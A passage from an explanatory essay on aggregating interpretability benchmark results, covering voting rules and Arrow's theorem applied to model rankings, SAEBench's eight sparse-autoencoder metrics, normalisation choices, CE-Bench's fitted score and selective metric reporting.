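Only Drori's two models share an architecture and training data, so only a comparison between them isolates the effect of sparsity. The sparse model's rate is 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times on the strictest test. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the programs, although the rates changed by up to 30 percentage points.

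These rates depend on what the programs can express. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' string-closing circuit, the best program that used only the current piece of text scored −0.98, while one that could also use the previous few pieces scored 0.83. A passing program describes only when a weight matters, not what it does. Still, if more of a sparse model's edges have simple descriptions, an edge there may take less effort to understand than one in a dense model, and the sixteenfold gap in edge counts could understate the sparse model's advantage.

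Researchers have compared architectures by their number of interpretable parts since at least 2017, when Bau, Zhou and colleagues published *Network Dissection*. They looked for units in image-recognition networks that respond to a concept people had labelled in pictures, and counted the different concepts each network detected. A follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), ranked ResNet first by this count, ahead of DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. VGG ranked first when the researchers divided the count by the number of units in the layer. They preferred the undivided count because it better reflects the range of concepts a network covers.

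Counts and shares lead to different conclusions for Drori's models too. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. If the strictest pass rates hold throughout both models, then for every 100,000 weights, the dense model has 1,500 that pass the test and 98,500 that don't. The sparse model has 2,000 nonzero weights, of which 192 pass and 1,808 don't. The dense model therefore has almost eight times as many weights with a tested description, but also 54 times as many without one. Someone trying to understand a whole model still has to explain the weights without one, and by that count the sparse model does far better.

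## What do rankings and majority votes keep, and what do they lose?

When metrics have no common unit, a researcher can ignore the sizes of the scores and use only the order of the entrants on each task. Four well-known rules do this.

Average rank is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781. With m entrants, the best on a task gets m − 1 points, the next gets m − 2, and the last gets none. An entrant's points on a task are also the number of rivals it beats there. Dividing by the number of rivals and averaging over tasks gives its mean win rate, the chance that it beats a random rival on a random task. Without ties,

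mean win rate = (m − average rank) / (m − 1),

so average rank, the Borda count and mean win rate all produce the same ranking.

Pairwise majority, which the Marquis de Condorcet studied in 1785, compares entrants two at a time and puts A above B if A wins on more tasks. An entrant that beats every other this way is a Condorcet winner. Kemeny's rule, from 1959, chooses the ordering that disagrees least with the tasks. An ordering's disagreement is the number of pairs that each task ranks the other way round, added up over all tasks.

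Rankings and majority votes use only the order of the systems on each task, and applying an increasing function to a task's scores leaves that order unchanged. Anyone can therefore replace accuracy with log-odds on one task and square the edge counts on another without changing the result. With any of the three means, these changes can alter the result. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. The table adds a column in which the scores on task 3 are divided by ten.

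| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Total | Total after rescaling task 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 5 | 10 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **16.72** | 7.72 | 13 |
| B | 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 0.01 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 19.61 | 7.91 | 12 |
| C | 0.0 | 3 | 15 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 20.23 | **6.73** | **11** |

A has the best total only because it leads C by 5 points on task 3. After the rescaling, C has the best total. C is first by average rank both before and after.

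### Small leads and large ones

Rankings and majority votes ignore the sizes of the scores, so they don't show how far apart two entrants are. Here are invented accuracies for two entrants on three tasks.

| Entrant | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Arithmetic mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.501 | 0.701 | 0.400 | 0.534 | **1.33** |
| B | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.800 | **0.667** | 1.67 |

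A wins by all four order-based rules, although it leads by 0.001 on two tasks and trails by 0.4 on the third. If each task has 1,000 examples, each of A's wins comes from one extra correct answer, and a new sample could easily reverse it. Someone who values every correct answer equally should prefer B. But if the three tasks had unrelated scales, nobody could say that a gap of 0.4 on one was larger than a gap of 0.001 on another.

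With more entrants, average rank partly reflects how far apart scores are, because a large gap usually has other entrants in it. If ten entrants score between A and B on task 3, A ranks eleven places below B there instead of one. But that difference can change when other entrants join or leave, even if A's and B's scores stay the same.

### Adding a third entrant

In the next invented example, A beats B on three of five tasks and has the better average rank until C joins.

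| Entrant | Score on tasks 1 to 3 | Score on tasks 4 and 5 | Average rank without C | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | **1.4** | 1.8 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 1.6 | **1.6** |
| C | 40 | 55 | – | 2.6 |

C is worse than B on every task, but it beats A on the last two. Adding C therefore pushes A down to third place on those tasks and leaves B's ranks unchanged, so average rank violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. A developer could move a method up the table by also entering a slightly worse version of it, and entering several variants of one SAE design could have the same effect unintentionally.

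In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found such reversals in real results for 44 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. For world history, they averaged the ranks of 15 models on accuracy, speed and length of output. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on speed but not GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 finished ahead of Claude. HELM, the suite of tests that supplied these results, is one of several that rank models by mean win rate.

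### Majority cycles

Pairwise majority avoids this problem, because a third entrant doesn't affect the vote between two others. But the votes may not produce a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the questions on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | **0.65** | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | **0.32** | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | **1.00** |

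GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model therefore loses to another on two of the three metrics. A search over different models and sets of three metrics found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Kemeny's rule always produces at least one ordering, but here three orderings tie. The ordering GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 has four pairwise disagreements with the metrics in total, and so do the two orderings that follow the same cycle but start with a different model. When the pairwise majorities contain no cycles or ties, Kemeny's rule gives the same ranking as they do.

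Finding Kemeny's ordering is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every large case. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximated it with the Borda count. Interpretability benchmarks usually have few enough entrants that a computer can find the exact ordering. For example, the seven SAE designs in SAEBench have only 5,040 possible orderings, which a computer can check in an instant.

### Arrow's theorem

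The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule based only on order has some defect of this kind. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies his theorem to benchmarks, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and two tasks, no rule meets all five of these conditions.

| Condition | What it demands | A rule that fails it |
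|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings | Majority voting restricted to combinations without cycles |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, possibly with ties | Pairwise majority |
| Weak Pareto | If every task puts A above B, so does the result | Alphabetical order |
| Non-dictatorship | No single task always decides the result | Ranking by one task |
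| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of A and B depends only on how each task orders A and B | Average rank, mean win rate, Kemeny's rule |

A standard proof uses the same pattern of rankings as the cycle. A group of tasks is decisive if the result puts one entrant above another whenever every task in the group does. By weak Pareto, all the tasks together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split into two parts, G and H. The tasks in G rank the entrants A, B, C, those in H rank them B, C, A, and all remaining tasks rank them C, A, B. Both G and H put B above C, so the result must too. If the result also puts A above C, it agrees with G against every other task. If it doesn't, B must be above A because B is above C, and the result agrees with H against every other task. By independence, the result for that pair doesn't depend on where other entrants are ranked. A few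 more steps extend this to every pair, so either G or H is decisive alone. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive task, which is a dictator.

Independence can fail even when the set of candidates stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 15 voters rank four candidates, and z beats x by 52 Borda points to 51. One voter then moves the other two candidates, one to just below x and one to just above z. Now x beats z by 52 to 51, although every voter still orders x and z as before. In a benchmark, retraining two methods could reverse the order of two others in the same way.

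### Do the actual scores help?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Arrow used only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Benchmarks have numerical scores, but his theorem still applies to them if each task has its own interval scale, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970.

This is because independence lets a rule compare A and B using only their own two scores on each task. If the unit and zero point can be chosen freely, scores of 0.500 and 0.501 can be rescaled to 0 and 1, and so can scores of 0.400 and 0.800. Only the order of the two scores stays the same under every such rescaling, and that is the same information Arrow started with. This also explains Ebert and Welsch's result that, when tasks have separate units and zero points, the only possible rule is to rank by a single task.

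Numbers do help once something about them is comparable across tasks. *Social Choice Theory* describes three cases, which have direct equivalents in interpretability.

| What the tasks share | A rule this allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A unit | Compare sums or arithmetic means | Every correct answer by a probe is worth the same |
| Levels, so that a score on one task can be higher than a score on another | Compare each entrant's worst task | A method is only as good as its least faithful circuit |
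| A meaningful zero | Count the tasks with scores below zero | Circuits that favour the wrong answer more than the disabled network does |

The geometric mean is also possible, because it compares ratios. Scoring the best entrant on each task 1 and the worst 0 creates a shared unit, but that unit depends on who else entered, so a new entrant can still reverse the order of two others.

### When majority voting gives a consistent ranking

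Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the combinations that cause problems. *Beyond Arrow* treats metrics as voters and describes three patterns under which pairwise majority gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other conditions.

- **Single-peaked:** the entrants fit on a line so that each metric is highest at one point and falls off on both sides.
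- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more entrants contains a smaller group that every metric puts entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree on at most one pair of entrants.

The guarantees for single-peaked and group-separable rankings also require an odd number of metrics.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns on MMLU with 83 sets of models and 42 sets of metrics. For 46.5% of the combinations, at least one pattern held in all 57 subjects. The table shows how often each property held in a single subject with three metrics.

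| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

The high figures are less encouraging than they look, because the accuracy metrics differ only in how strictly they match an answer's text and therefore nearly always agree. Two of them outvote an efficiency metric on almost every pair, so the consistent ranking in the second row is mostly the accuracy ranking.

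Agreement was rarer in two collections of results for conventional classifiers. The first used accuracy and two measures of robustness; 17 of its 63 datasets met at least one condition, although 51 had a consistent majority ranking. The second used accuracy, training time and test time; 4 of its 80 datasets met at least one condition, and 40 had a consistent majority ranking.

Some interpretability results fit the patterns. The MaxBench ratings of three steering methods for Gemma-3-1B meet all three conditions. Difference in means comes last on concept, instruction following and fluency, while prompting beats the embedding baseline on two of the three. SAEs of one design trained at different L0 values also have a natural order. Reconstruction usually improves as L0 rises, and other metrics may be best at low or middle values. If every metric has a single peak when the SAEs are ordered by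 L0, and the number of metrics is odd, the SAE at the median peak beats each of the others in a majority vote.

Different SAE designs have no obvious order of this kind. A quick check is to count the designs that come last on at least one metric. If there are more than two, the rankings aren't single-peaked, because only the designs at the two ends of the line can come last. When three metrics rank seven models at random, the rankings are single-peaked in only 0.4% of cases. SAEBench compares seven designs on eight metrics, and an even number of metrics also makes tied votes possible.

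Even when a condition is met, the majority ranking may be uninformative. Among weight-sparse transformers of a fixed size, for example, those with smaller circuits tend to predict less well. If circuit size and prediction rank every pair of models in opposite orders, the majority order of each pair depends on whichever third metric is added, so the majority ranking is the same as the ranking by that metric.

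If none of the patterns holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether the majority votes happen to be consistent, and then whether one entrant beats all the others (a Condorcet winner). If neither is true, they report the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. A winner is often easier to find than a full ranking. There was a Condorcet winner in 61 of the 80 datasets with training and test times.

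SAEBench's Matryoshka design is another likely example. It is best on five of eight metrics at L0 between 40 and 200, so if those are the same five metrics throughout that range, it beats every rival there by at least five votes to three. Average rank might not put it first. If it came last among the seven designs on the other three metrics, its average rank would be 3.25, while a design that came second on the five metrics and first on the three would average 1.63.

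### Diverse tasks and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt measured how much benchmark rankings can change in practice. Their diversity score is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. They also measured sensitivity, the most they could alter the final ranking by making changes that should be irrelevant.

For seven benchmarks that average scores, the researchers made an irrelevant change by replacing some of the correct labels in a task with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards chance and shrinks all the gaps between models on that task by the same factor. For eleven benchmarks that use mean win rate, they ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added some of the remaining models, chosen to disturb that ranking as much as possible.

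More diverse benchmarks tended to have a larger share of pairs that changed order. The correlation was 0.96 for benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 for those that use win rates.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Largest move by one model, as a share of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% | 86% |

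On more than half of the eleven benchmarks that use win rates, adding weaker models could move a top model by at least half the positions in the ranking.

These are the worst cases an optimiser could find, so most real changes would affect the rankings less. Zhang and Hardt allowed the gaps on one task to shrink to 1% of their original size, or less where tasks differed greatly in spread. When they had to keep at least half of each task's labels, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, although one model could still move by 45% of the ranking.

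Shrinking the gaps between models' scores on one task affects the mean in the same way as changing that task's unit. Either change can reverse the order of two models' means only if the tasks rank those models differently. Someone who thinks correct answers on different tasks have comparable value would consider such a change relevant. Interpretability benchmarks are especially exposed to these reversals because they deliberately include different metrics.

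### Re-ranking the language benchmarks

The case for replacing means with rankings came from language benchmarks. In 2022, Colombo and colleagues used the Borda count to re-rank 105 systems on GLUE, 24 on SuperGLUE and 15 on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark. Kendall's correlation between these rankings and rankings by arithmetic mean was 0.92 for GLUE, 0.91 for SuperGLUE and 0.82 for XTREME, where 1 means that two rankings agree on every pair and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. The best system stayed the same on all three benchmarks, but the third-best system on XTREME fell to sixth.

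The choice of rule mattered more when the scores being combined were for individual texts, such as summaries and translations. The mean and two versions of the Borda count chose three different winners on eight of nine datasets. One version of the Borda count pooled the rankings from every text and metric at once, and the other first combined the rankings from all texts within each metric.

Colombo and colleagues also simulated 20 systems with a known order on 20 tasks, then reversed the order on some tasks. Ranking by mean score put more than three quarters of the pairs of systems in the wrong order once two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how clearly the systems differed. The two-step Borda count did as badly only when ten or eleven tasks were reversed. But in most of these simulations, the systems' average scores were further apart on the reversed tasks than on the others, which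 gave the reversed tasks extra weight in the mean.

In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) tested eight voting rules. On GLUE, humans ranked 15th of 30 entrants by arithmetic mean but second by plurality, which counts only first places, because they were the best on several tasks. On SuperGLUE, no entrant was a Condorcet winner, meaning one that beats every other entrant in a head-to-head majority vote across tasks.

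The researchers also measured violations of independence by starting with two random systems, adding others one at a time, and counting how often an addition changed the order of the original pair. The table gives averages over 50 runs on GLUE. Copeland's rule ranks systems by their majority wins minus losses, and minimax ranks them by their worst majority defeat.

| Rule | Changes of order | Tied systems |
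|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0 | 1 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 6 |
| Minimax | 2.9 | 21 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 25 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean never violates independence because each system's mean depends only on its own scores. Copeland's rule and minimax changed the order less often than Borda but left more systems tied.

Using ranks doesn't remove the need for weights, because if every metric gets one vote, a property measured by more metrics counts for more. Rofin and colleagues ranked seven language models on performance, efficiency and fairness. DeBERTa was first on average performance. When every metric had one vote, it came last, largely because each task had four measures of efficiency. With a weight of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 each for efficiency and fairness, it came fifth. It came fourth when they ranked the models within each of the three groups before combining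 the groups. Anyone combining rankings from SAEBench would also have to decide how many votes to give metrics that measure related things.

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to include in a model's training data to move it into first place. They did this for 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The median was 22 tasks under mean win rate, 13 under the arithmetic mean, and 12 under pairwise majority. A very high score on one task can make up for several poor ones in a mean, but once a model is first on a task, scoring higher doesn't raise its win rate. The calculation keeps the list of competitors fixed, so it leaves out the easier trick of entering a slightly worse copy of a model, which can change the ranking under mean win rate but not under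 the arithmetic mean.

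## Can SAEBench's metrics be combined into one score?

Karvonen and colleagues say their metrics "cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score", but saying that the Matryoshka design wins on five out of eight already combines them.

### The eight metrics

The benchmark covers SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with L0 from 20 to 1,000. Its metrics fall into four groups of unequal size.

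| Group | Metric | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Accuracy of a classifier that sees only the latent most relevant to a concept, over 35 yes/no tasks such as recognising a profession or a language |
| Concept detection | Absorption | How much of the SAE's signal for a word's first letter sits in the main latents for that letter, instead of in latents that have absorbed it |
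| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model's description of a latent predicts which texts activate it |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | How many dangerous biology questions the model gets wrong after suppression of the relevant latents, if it keeps 99% of its accuracy elsewhere |
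| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How far removing 20 latents corrects a biased classifier |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | How far removing 20 latents harms the classifier for one concept more than those for others |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | How well an edit changes one fact about a city or person and leaves other facts alone |

For SCR, SAEBench trains a classifier on texts in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learns gender along with profession. The latents most closely tied to gender are then removed, and the classifier is tested on balanced texts. If its accuracy on them was 60% before the removal and 69% after, and a classifier trained directly on profession gets 90%, the score is (69 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 0.3. For TPP, if removing the latents for "attorney" lowers the attorney classifier's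 accuracy by 12 points and the other classifiers' accuracy by 3 points on average, attorney contributes 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09.

### Results by metric

Matryoshka's five wins, for SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, are on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. On their project website, Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about one of the five and call Matryoshka only "near best" on sparse probing. It also trails on reconstruction. Below an L0 of 100, BatchTopK recovers the most loss, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-anneal and ReLU. (BatchTopK keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold.)

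ReLU, the original design, scores worse than the other designs on five metrics, but it scores best on sparse probing when L0 is above 200. Other rankings also change with L0. TPP and RAVEL scores are best at L0 values above 400, while automated interpretability scores are usually better at low L0. Wider SAEs reconstruct better and have latents that are easier to describe, but most designs get worse on absorption and SCR as width increases. Matryoshka mostly avoids this decline, so its lead is clearest at the largest width and may disappear at smaller ones.

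Training details can matter as much as an SAE's design. In the first release of SAEBench, ReLU SAEs had less absorption than newer designs. After the researchers improved the ReLU training, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. The researchers think the earlier result came from the large number of latents that never activated.

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs of four designs with settings based on SAEBench's and published all eight scores. These are their results for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, at the settings closest to an L0 of 80. Higher is better on every metric.

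| Metric | ReLU | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.776 | 0.731 | 0.718 | **0.782** |
| Absorption | 0.482 | 0.750 | 0.729 | **0.980** |
| Automated interpretability | **0.844** | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.820 |
| Loss recovered | 0.979 | **0.990** | **0.990** | 0.987 |
| Unlearning | 0.030 | **0.168** | 0.133 | 0.062 |
| SCR | 0.146 | 0.261 | 0.255 | **0.433** |
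| TPP | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.022 | **0.091** |
| RAVEL | 0.573 | 0.584 | 0.582 | **0.607** |
| *L0* | *107* | *81* | *83* | *80* |

Matryoshka again leads on the same five metrics. At an L0 of about 160, however, JumpReLU overtakes it on RAVEL and ReLU overtakes it on sparse probing, while Matryoshka takes first place on automated interpretability. With 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 80, Matryoshka leads outright only on absorption, SCR and TPP, and ties with ReLU on two other metrics.

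### Three reasons against a single score

Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons for not combining the metrics: users have different priorities, the metrics have different scales, and some metrics are noisier than others.

How much each SAEBench metric should count is a matter of values. Someone who wants to remove gender bias from a classifier may care a lot about SCR and very little about unlearning. No measurement can determine the right weights for everyone, but a user with a specific purpose can choose weights and defend them.

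All eight SAEBench scores are built from proportions or from losses whose unit cancels, so none has a unit like metres or feet. Anyone who accepts the built-in baselines can treat the scores as absolute, which makes comparing their arithmetic means meaningful in the technical sense. But the comparison still assumes that 0.1 on absorption is worth as much as 0.1 on TPP. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, 0.1 is less than half the gap between the second-best and worst designs on absorption, but more than the gap between the best and worst on TPP. Rescaling can even out the spreads, but someone still has to decide how much an improvement on each metric should count.

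Noise is a statistical problem that more test data or repeated training can reduce. An audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), found that the metrics differ greatly in how noisy they are, and it advises against using SCR and TPP at all. A researcher could give noisy metrics less weight, but those weights would not reflect importance, since a highly repeatable metric can measure something nobody needs.

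Karvonen and colleagues' claim that SAEBench's metrics cannot be combined into one score is therefore right for a general-purpose score but too strong for a score with a stated use. They informally trade the metrics off themselves when they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable balance.

### Four ways to put the metrics on one scale

Normalisation usually replaces a score s with (s − m)/r, where m is the zero point and r is the unit. Only r affects how arithmetic means of the normalised scores compare, and a metric with a smaller r gets more weight. Of four common methods, three differ in how they choose r, and the fourth uses only the order of the scores.

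| Method | What it treats as equal | Hidden weight of a metric | Can a new entrant reverse an old result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | Equal shares of the distance from a baseline to a ceiling | High if baseline and ceiling are close | No |
| Min-max | Equal shares of the distance from the worst entrant to the best | High if the entrants' extremes are close | Yes, if it sets a new best or worst |
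| z-scores | Equal numbers of standard deviations among the entrants | High if the entrants score alike | Yes, even from the middle of the field |
| Average rank | One place on any metric | High for a small lead that crosses many rivals | Yes, if it lands between two others |

Ghosh and colleagues' numbers show how much this matters. SAEBench supplies several candidates for the fixed anchors. On sparse probing, a classifier that reads a single number from the model's raw activations scores 0.65, which can serve as the zero point, with 1 as the ceiling. On RAVEL, the ceiling can be 0.87, the score of a supervised method. The zero point can be about 0.5, which an edit that does nothing would score because it changes none of the target facts and leaves all the others intact. For automated interpretability, the zero point can be 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. The other five metrics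 keep 0 and 1 as their anchors.

The next table compares Matryoshka with BatchTopK when each of the four groups gets a quarter of the weight, divided equally among its metrics. The last two columns exclude ReLU.

| Method | Matryoshka | BatchTopK | Matryoshka, no ReLU | BatchTopK, no ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchors | **0.63** | 0.58 | **0.63** | 0.58 |
| Min-max | **0.69** | 0.60 | 0.53 | **0.61** |
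| z-scores | **0.45** | 0.23 | 0.13 | **0.31** |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 2.13 | **2.00** | 1.88 | **1.63** |

Under min-max and z-score normalisation, whether BatchTopK or Matryoshka scores higher depends on whether ReLU is included. The main cause is loss recovered, where Matryoshka trails BatchTopK by 0.003. With ReLU included, the scores span 0.011, so that gap is about a quarter of the range. Without ReLU, the gap is the entire range, so min-max gives BatchTopK 1 and Matryoshka 0. A difference of 0.001 in loss recovered then changes the normalised score as much as a difference of 0.084 in absorption. Ghosh and colleagues trained one SAE per setting, so the 0.003 gap could be due to chance.

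A benchmark's organisers could prevent such reversals by always taking the minimum and maximum from the same list of reference SAEs. Min-max scaling would then have fixed anchors. The drawback is that later SAEs may score above 1 or below 0.

BatchTopK has the best average rank both times. Its 0.003 lead in loss recovered counts for one and a half places in the full field, while Matryoshka's 0.230 lead on absorption counts for one.

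Fixed anchors keep a score from depending on the other entrants, but the choice of anchors is open to dispute. If the zero point for sparse probing were a coin flip instead of 0.65, Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK on that metric would shrink from 0.15 to 0.10. A random baseline is the obvious zero point, but it can score high. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs in which part of the network stays close to its random starting values. One version matched fully trained ReLU SAEs on reconstruction and sometimes beat them. If such a baseline recovered 0.98 of the loss and were used as the zero point, the 0.003 gap would grow to 0.15 after rescaling, ReLU's score would be negative, and Matryoshka's overall lead would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

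All these results weight the four groups equally. If the eight metrics are weighted equally instead, disentanglement makes up half of the total weight and reconstruction an eighth, and Matryoshka beats BatchTopK under all four methods, with or without ReLU. For these two designs, the choice of weights therefore matters at least as much as the normalisation method.

### Five of eight

Counting first places, like any vote among metrics, gives more weight to properties that several metrics measure. Matryoshka's share of first places ranges from a third to a clear majority, depending on how the same results are counted.

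| What is counted | Matryoshka best on |
|---|---|
| All eight metrics | 5 of 8 |
| All eight, with "near best" on sparse probing not counted as a win | 4 of 8 |
| The four groups, each decided by a majority of its metrics | 2 of 4 |
| The six metrics left after removing SCR and TPP | 3 of 6 |
| Those six, with "near best" not counted as a win | 2 of 6 |

Karvonen and colleagues developed SCR and TPP from the same earlier method, and both metrics use the same two collections of texts, short biographies and Amazon reviews. Sparse probing uses these collections and three others. An SAE that represents professions well could therefore score higher on all three metrics.

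Reconstruction counts only once because the researchers chose one metric, loss recovered, to represent it. Their software also reports mean squared error, explained variance, cosine similarity and a measure of how much the model's predictions change. If those four counted separately and Matryoshka trailed on all of them, it would be best on five of twelve metrics.

Removing SCR and TPP also changes the majority vote between designs. In Ghosh and colleagues' results, Matryoshka beats BatchTopK on five metrics and loses on three. Without SCR and TPP, they tie at three each, so Matryoshka would no longer be a Condorcet winner.

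A count of wins can also understate Matryoshka's performance because it leaves out the size of each difference. Matryoshka leads by a wide margin on absorption, 0.980 to 0.750, and its deficit in loss recovered is tiny. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides some outside support for its strengths. It trained SAEs on artificial activations with known correct features, and Matryoshka SAEs scored best on probing and on matching those features, despite poor reconstruction. That is a reason to give reconstruction less weight than the other groups if the aim is to recover the features a model uses.

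### CE-Bench, a score fitted to another score

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, do publish a single interpretability score for SAEs. They wanted a cheaper test that needs no language model as judge. Their dataset has 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects, and the two stories in a pair describe opposites, such as an extremely powerful computer and a useless one. The contrastive score C is the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories. The independence score I is the largest deviation of any latent from its average over the whole dataset. The final score is

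C + I − 0.25 × S,

where S is the SAE's sparsity value, which appears to rise with the number of active latents.

The weight of 0.25 was chosen by searching for the value that agreed best with SAEBench's interpretability scores on 48 SAEs. The table shows the percentage of SAE pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order (about 50% by chance) and the correlation between the two rankings.

| Formula | Pairs in the same order | Rank correlation |
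|---|---|---|
| C + I | 70.1% | 0.55 |
| C + I − S | 75.5% | 0.68 |
| C + I − 0.25 × S | 77.3% | 0.71 |
| Final formula, with the mean over latents instead of the maximum | 70.9% | 0.58 |

Gulko and colleagues cite this agreement as a reason to trust CE-Bench, although they had used it to choose the formula. They also justify taking the maximum over latents partly by its better agreement with SAEBench. They don't report how well the two benchmarks agree on SAEs that weren't used to make these choices. A second set of 45 SAEs can't be used to check this because it has no published SAEBench scores. In the appendix, they nevertheless describe the agreement as achieved "with no supervision".

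The search tuned only one weight and tried a few options for pooling, so it probably didn't inflate the agreement by much, and even the version without S does better than chance. A more serious problem is that much of the agreement may come from S, because SAEs with fewer active latents tend to score higher on SAEBench's automated interpretability. Among Ghosh and colleagues' twelve SAEs with about 65,000 latents and full training data, ranking the SAE with the lower L0 first matches SAEBench's order for 58 of 66 pairs, or 88%. Gulko and colleagues used different SAEs, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. But CE-Bench should have to match SAEBench's order better than L0 alone does, and the paper doesn't report that comparison.

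The normalisation is also unclear. Gulko and colleagues say they apply min-max scaling to the differences before taking the largest. If they do this across the latents of one SAE, the largest is always 1, so every SAE gets the same contrastive score. But their worked example has a contrastive score of 109.27 and an independence score of 195.90, so they must rescale somewhere else or not at all. The meaning of the weight 0.25 depends on how they scale C and I, because changing the units of C and I changes how much S counts.

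Even with a perfect fit, CE-Bench would only substitute for one SAEBench metric, and it would share that metric's faults. The fitting procedure treats every disagreement between the two as an error in CE-Bench, so it can't reveal a mistake in SAEBench. CE-Bench also leaves out Matryoshka, for lack of reference scores, so it never tests the formula on the design that behaves least like the others. It could still be useful as a quick filter during development, as the paper suggests, with several metrics reported at the end. Choosing the formula on some designs and testing it on the rest would help show whether it works more widely.

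### Choosing which metrics to report

Researchers who don't combine their scores still affect the overall impression by choosing which metrics to report. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tested whether SAEs improve if the activations are first transformed to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. They reported five metrics, which they considered robust for small models, and left out absorption, automated interpretability, RAVEL and unlearning. The results for ReLU SAEs were as follows.

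| Metric | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | −2.6% |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | −5.0% |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | +7.2% |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | +54% |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | +372% |

Three metrics rise and two fall, but excluding SCR and TPP leaves one that rises and two that fall. For TopK SAEs, sparse probing was the only metric with a statistically significant improvement, and both reconstruction metrics fell.

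A percentage change also normalises each metric, dividing its change by the old score, so it gives the most weight to metrics that start near zero. TPP gained less than SCR (0.078 against 0.095), yet its percentage gain is almost seven times as large. The average of the five percentages is +85%, and TPP accounts for 87% of it. The percentage also depends on the direction of the comparison, since going back to unprocessed activations would lower TPP by only 79%.

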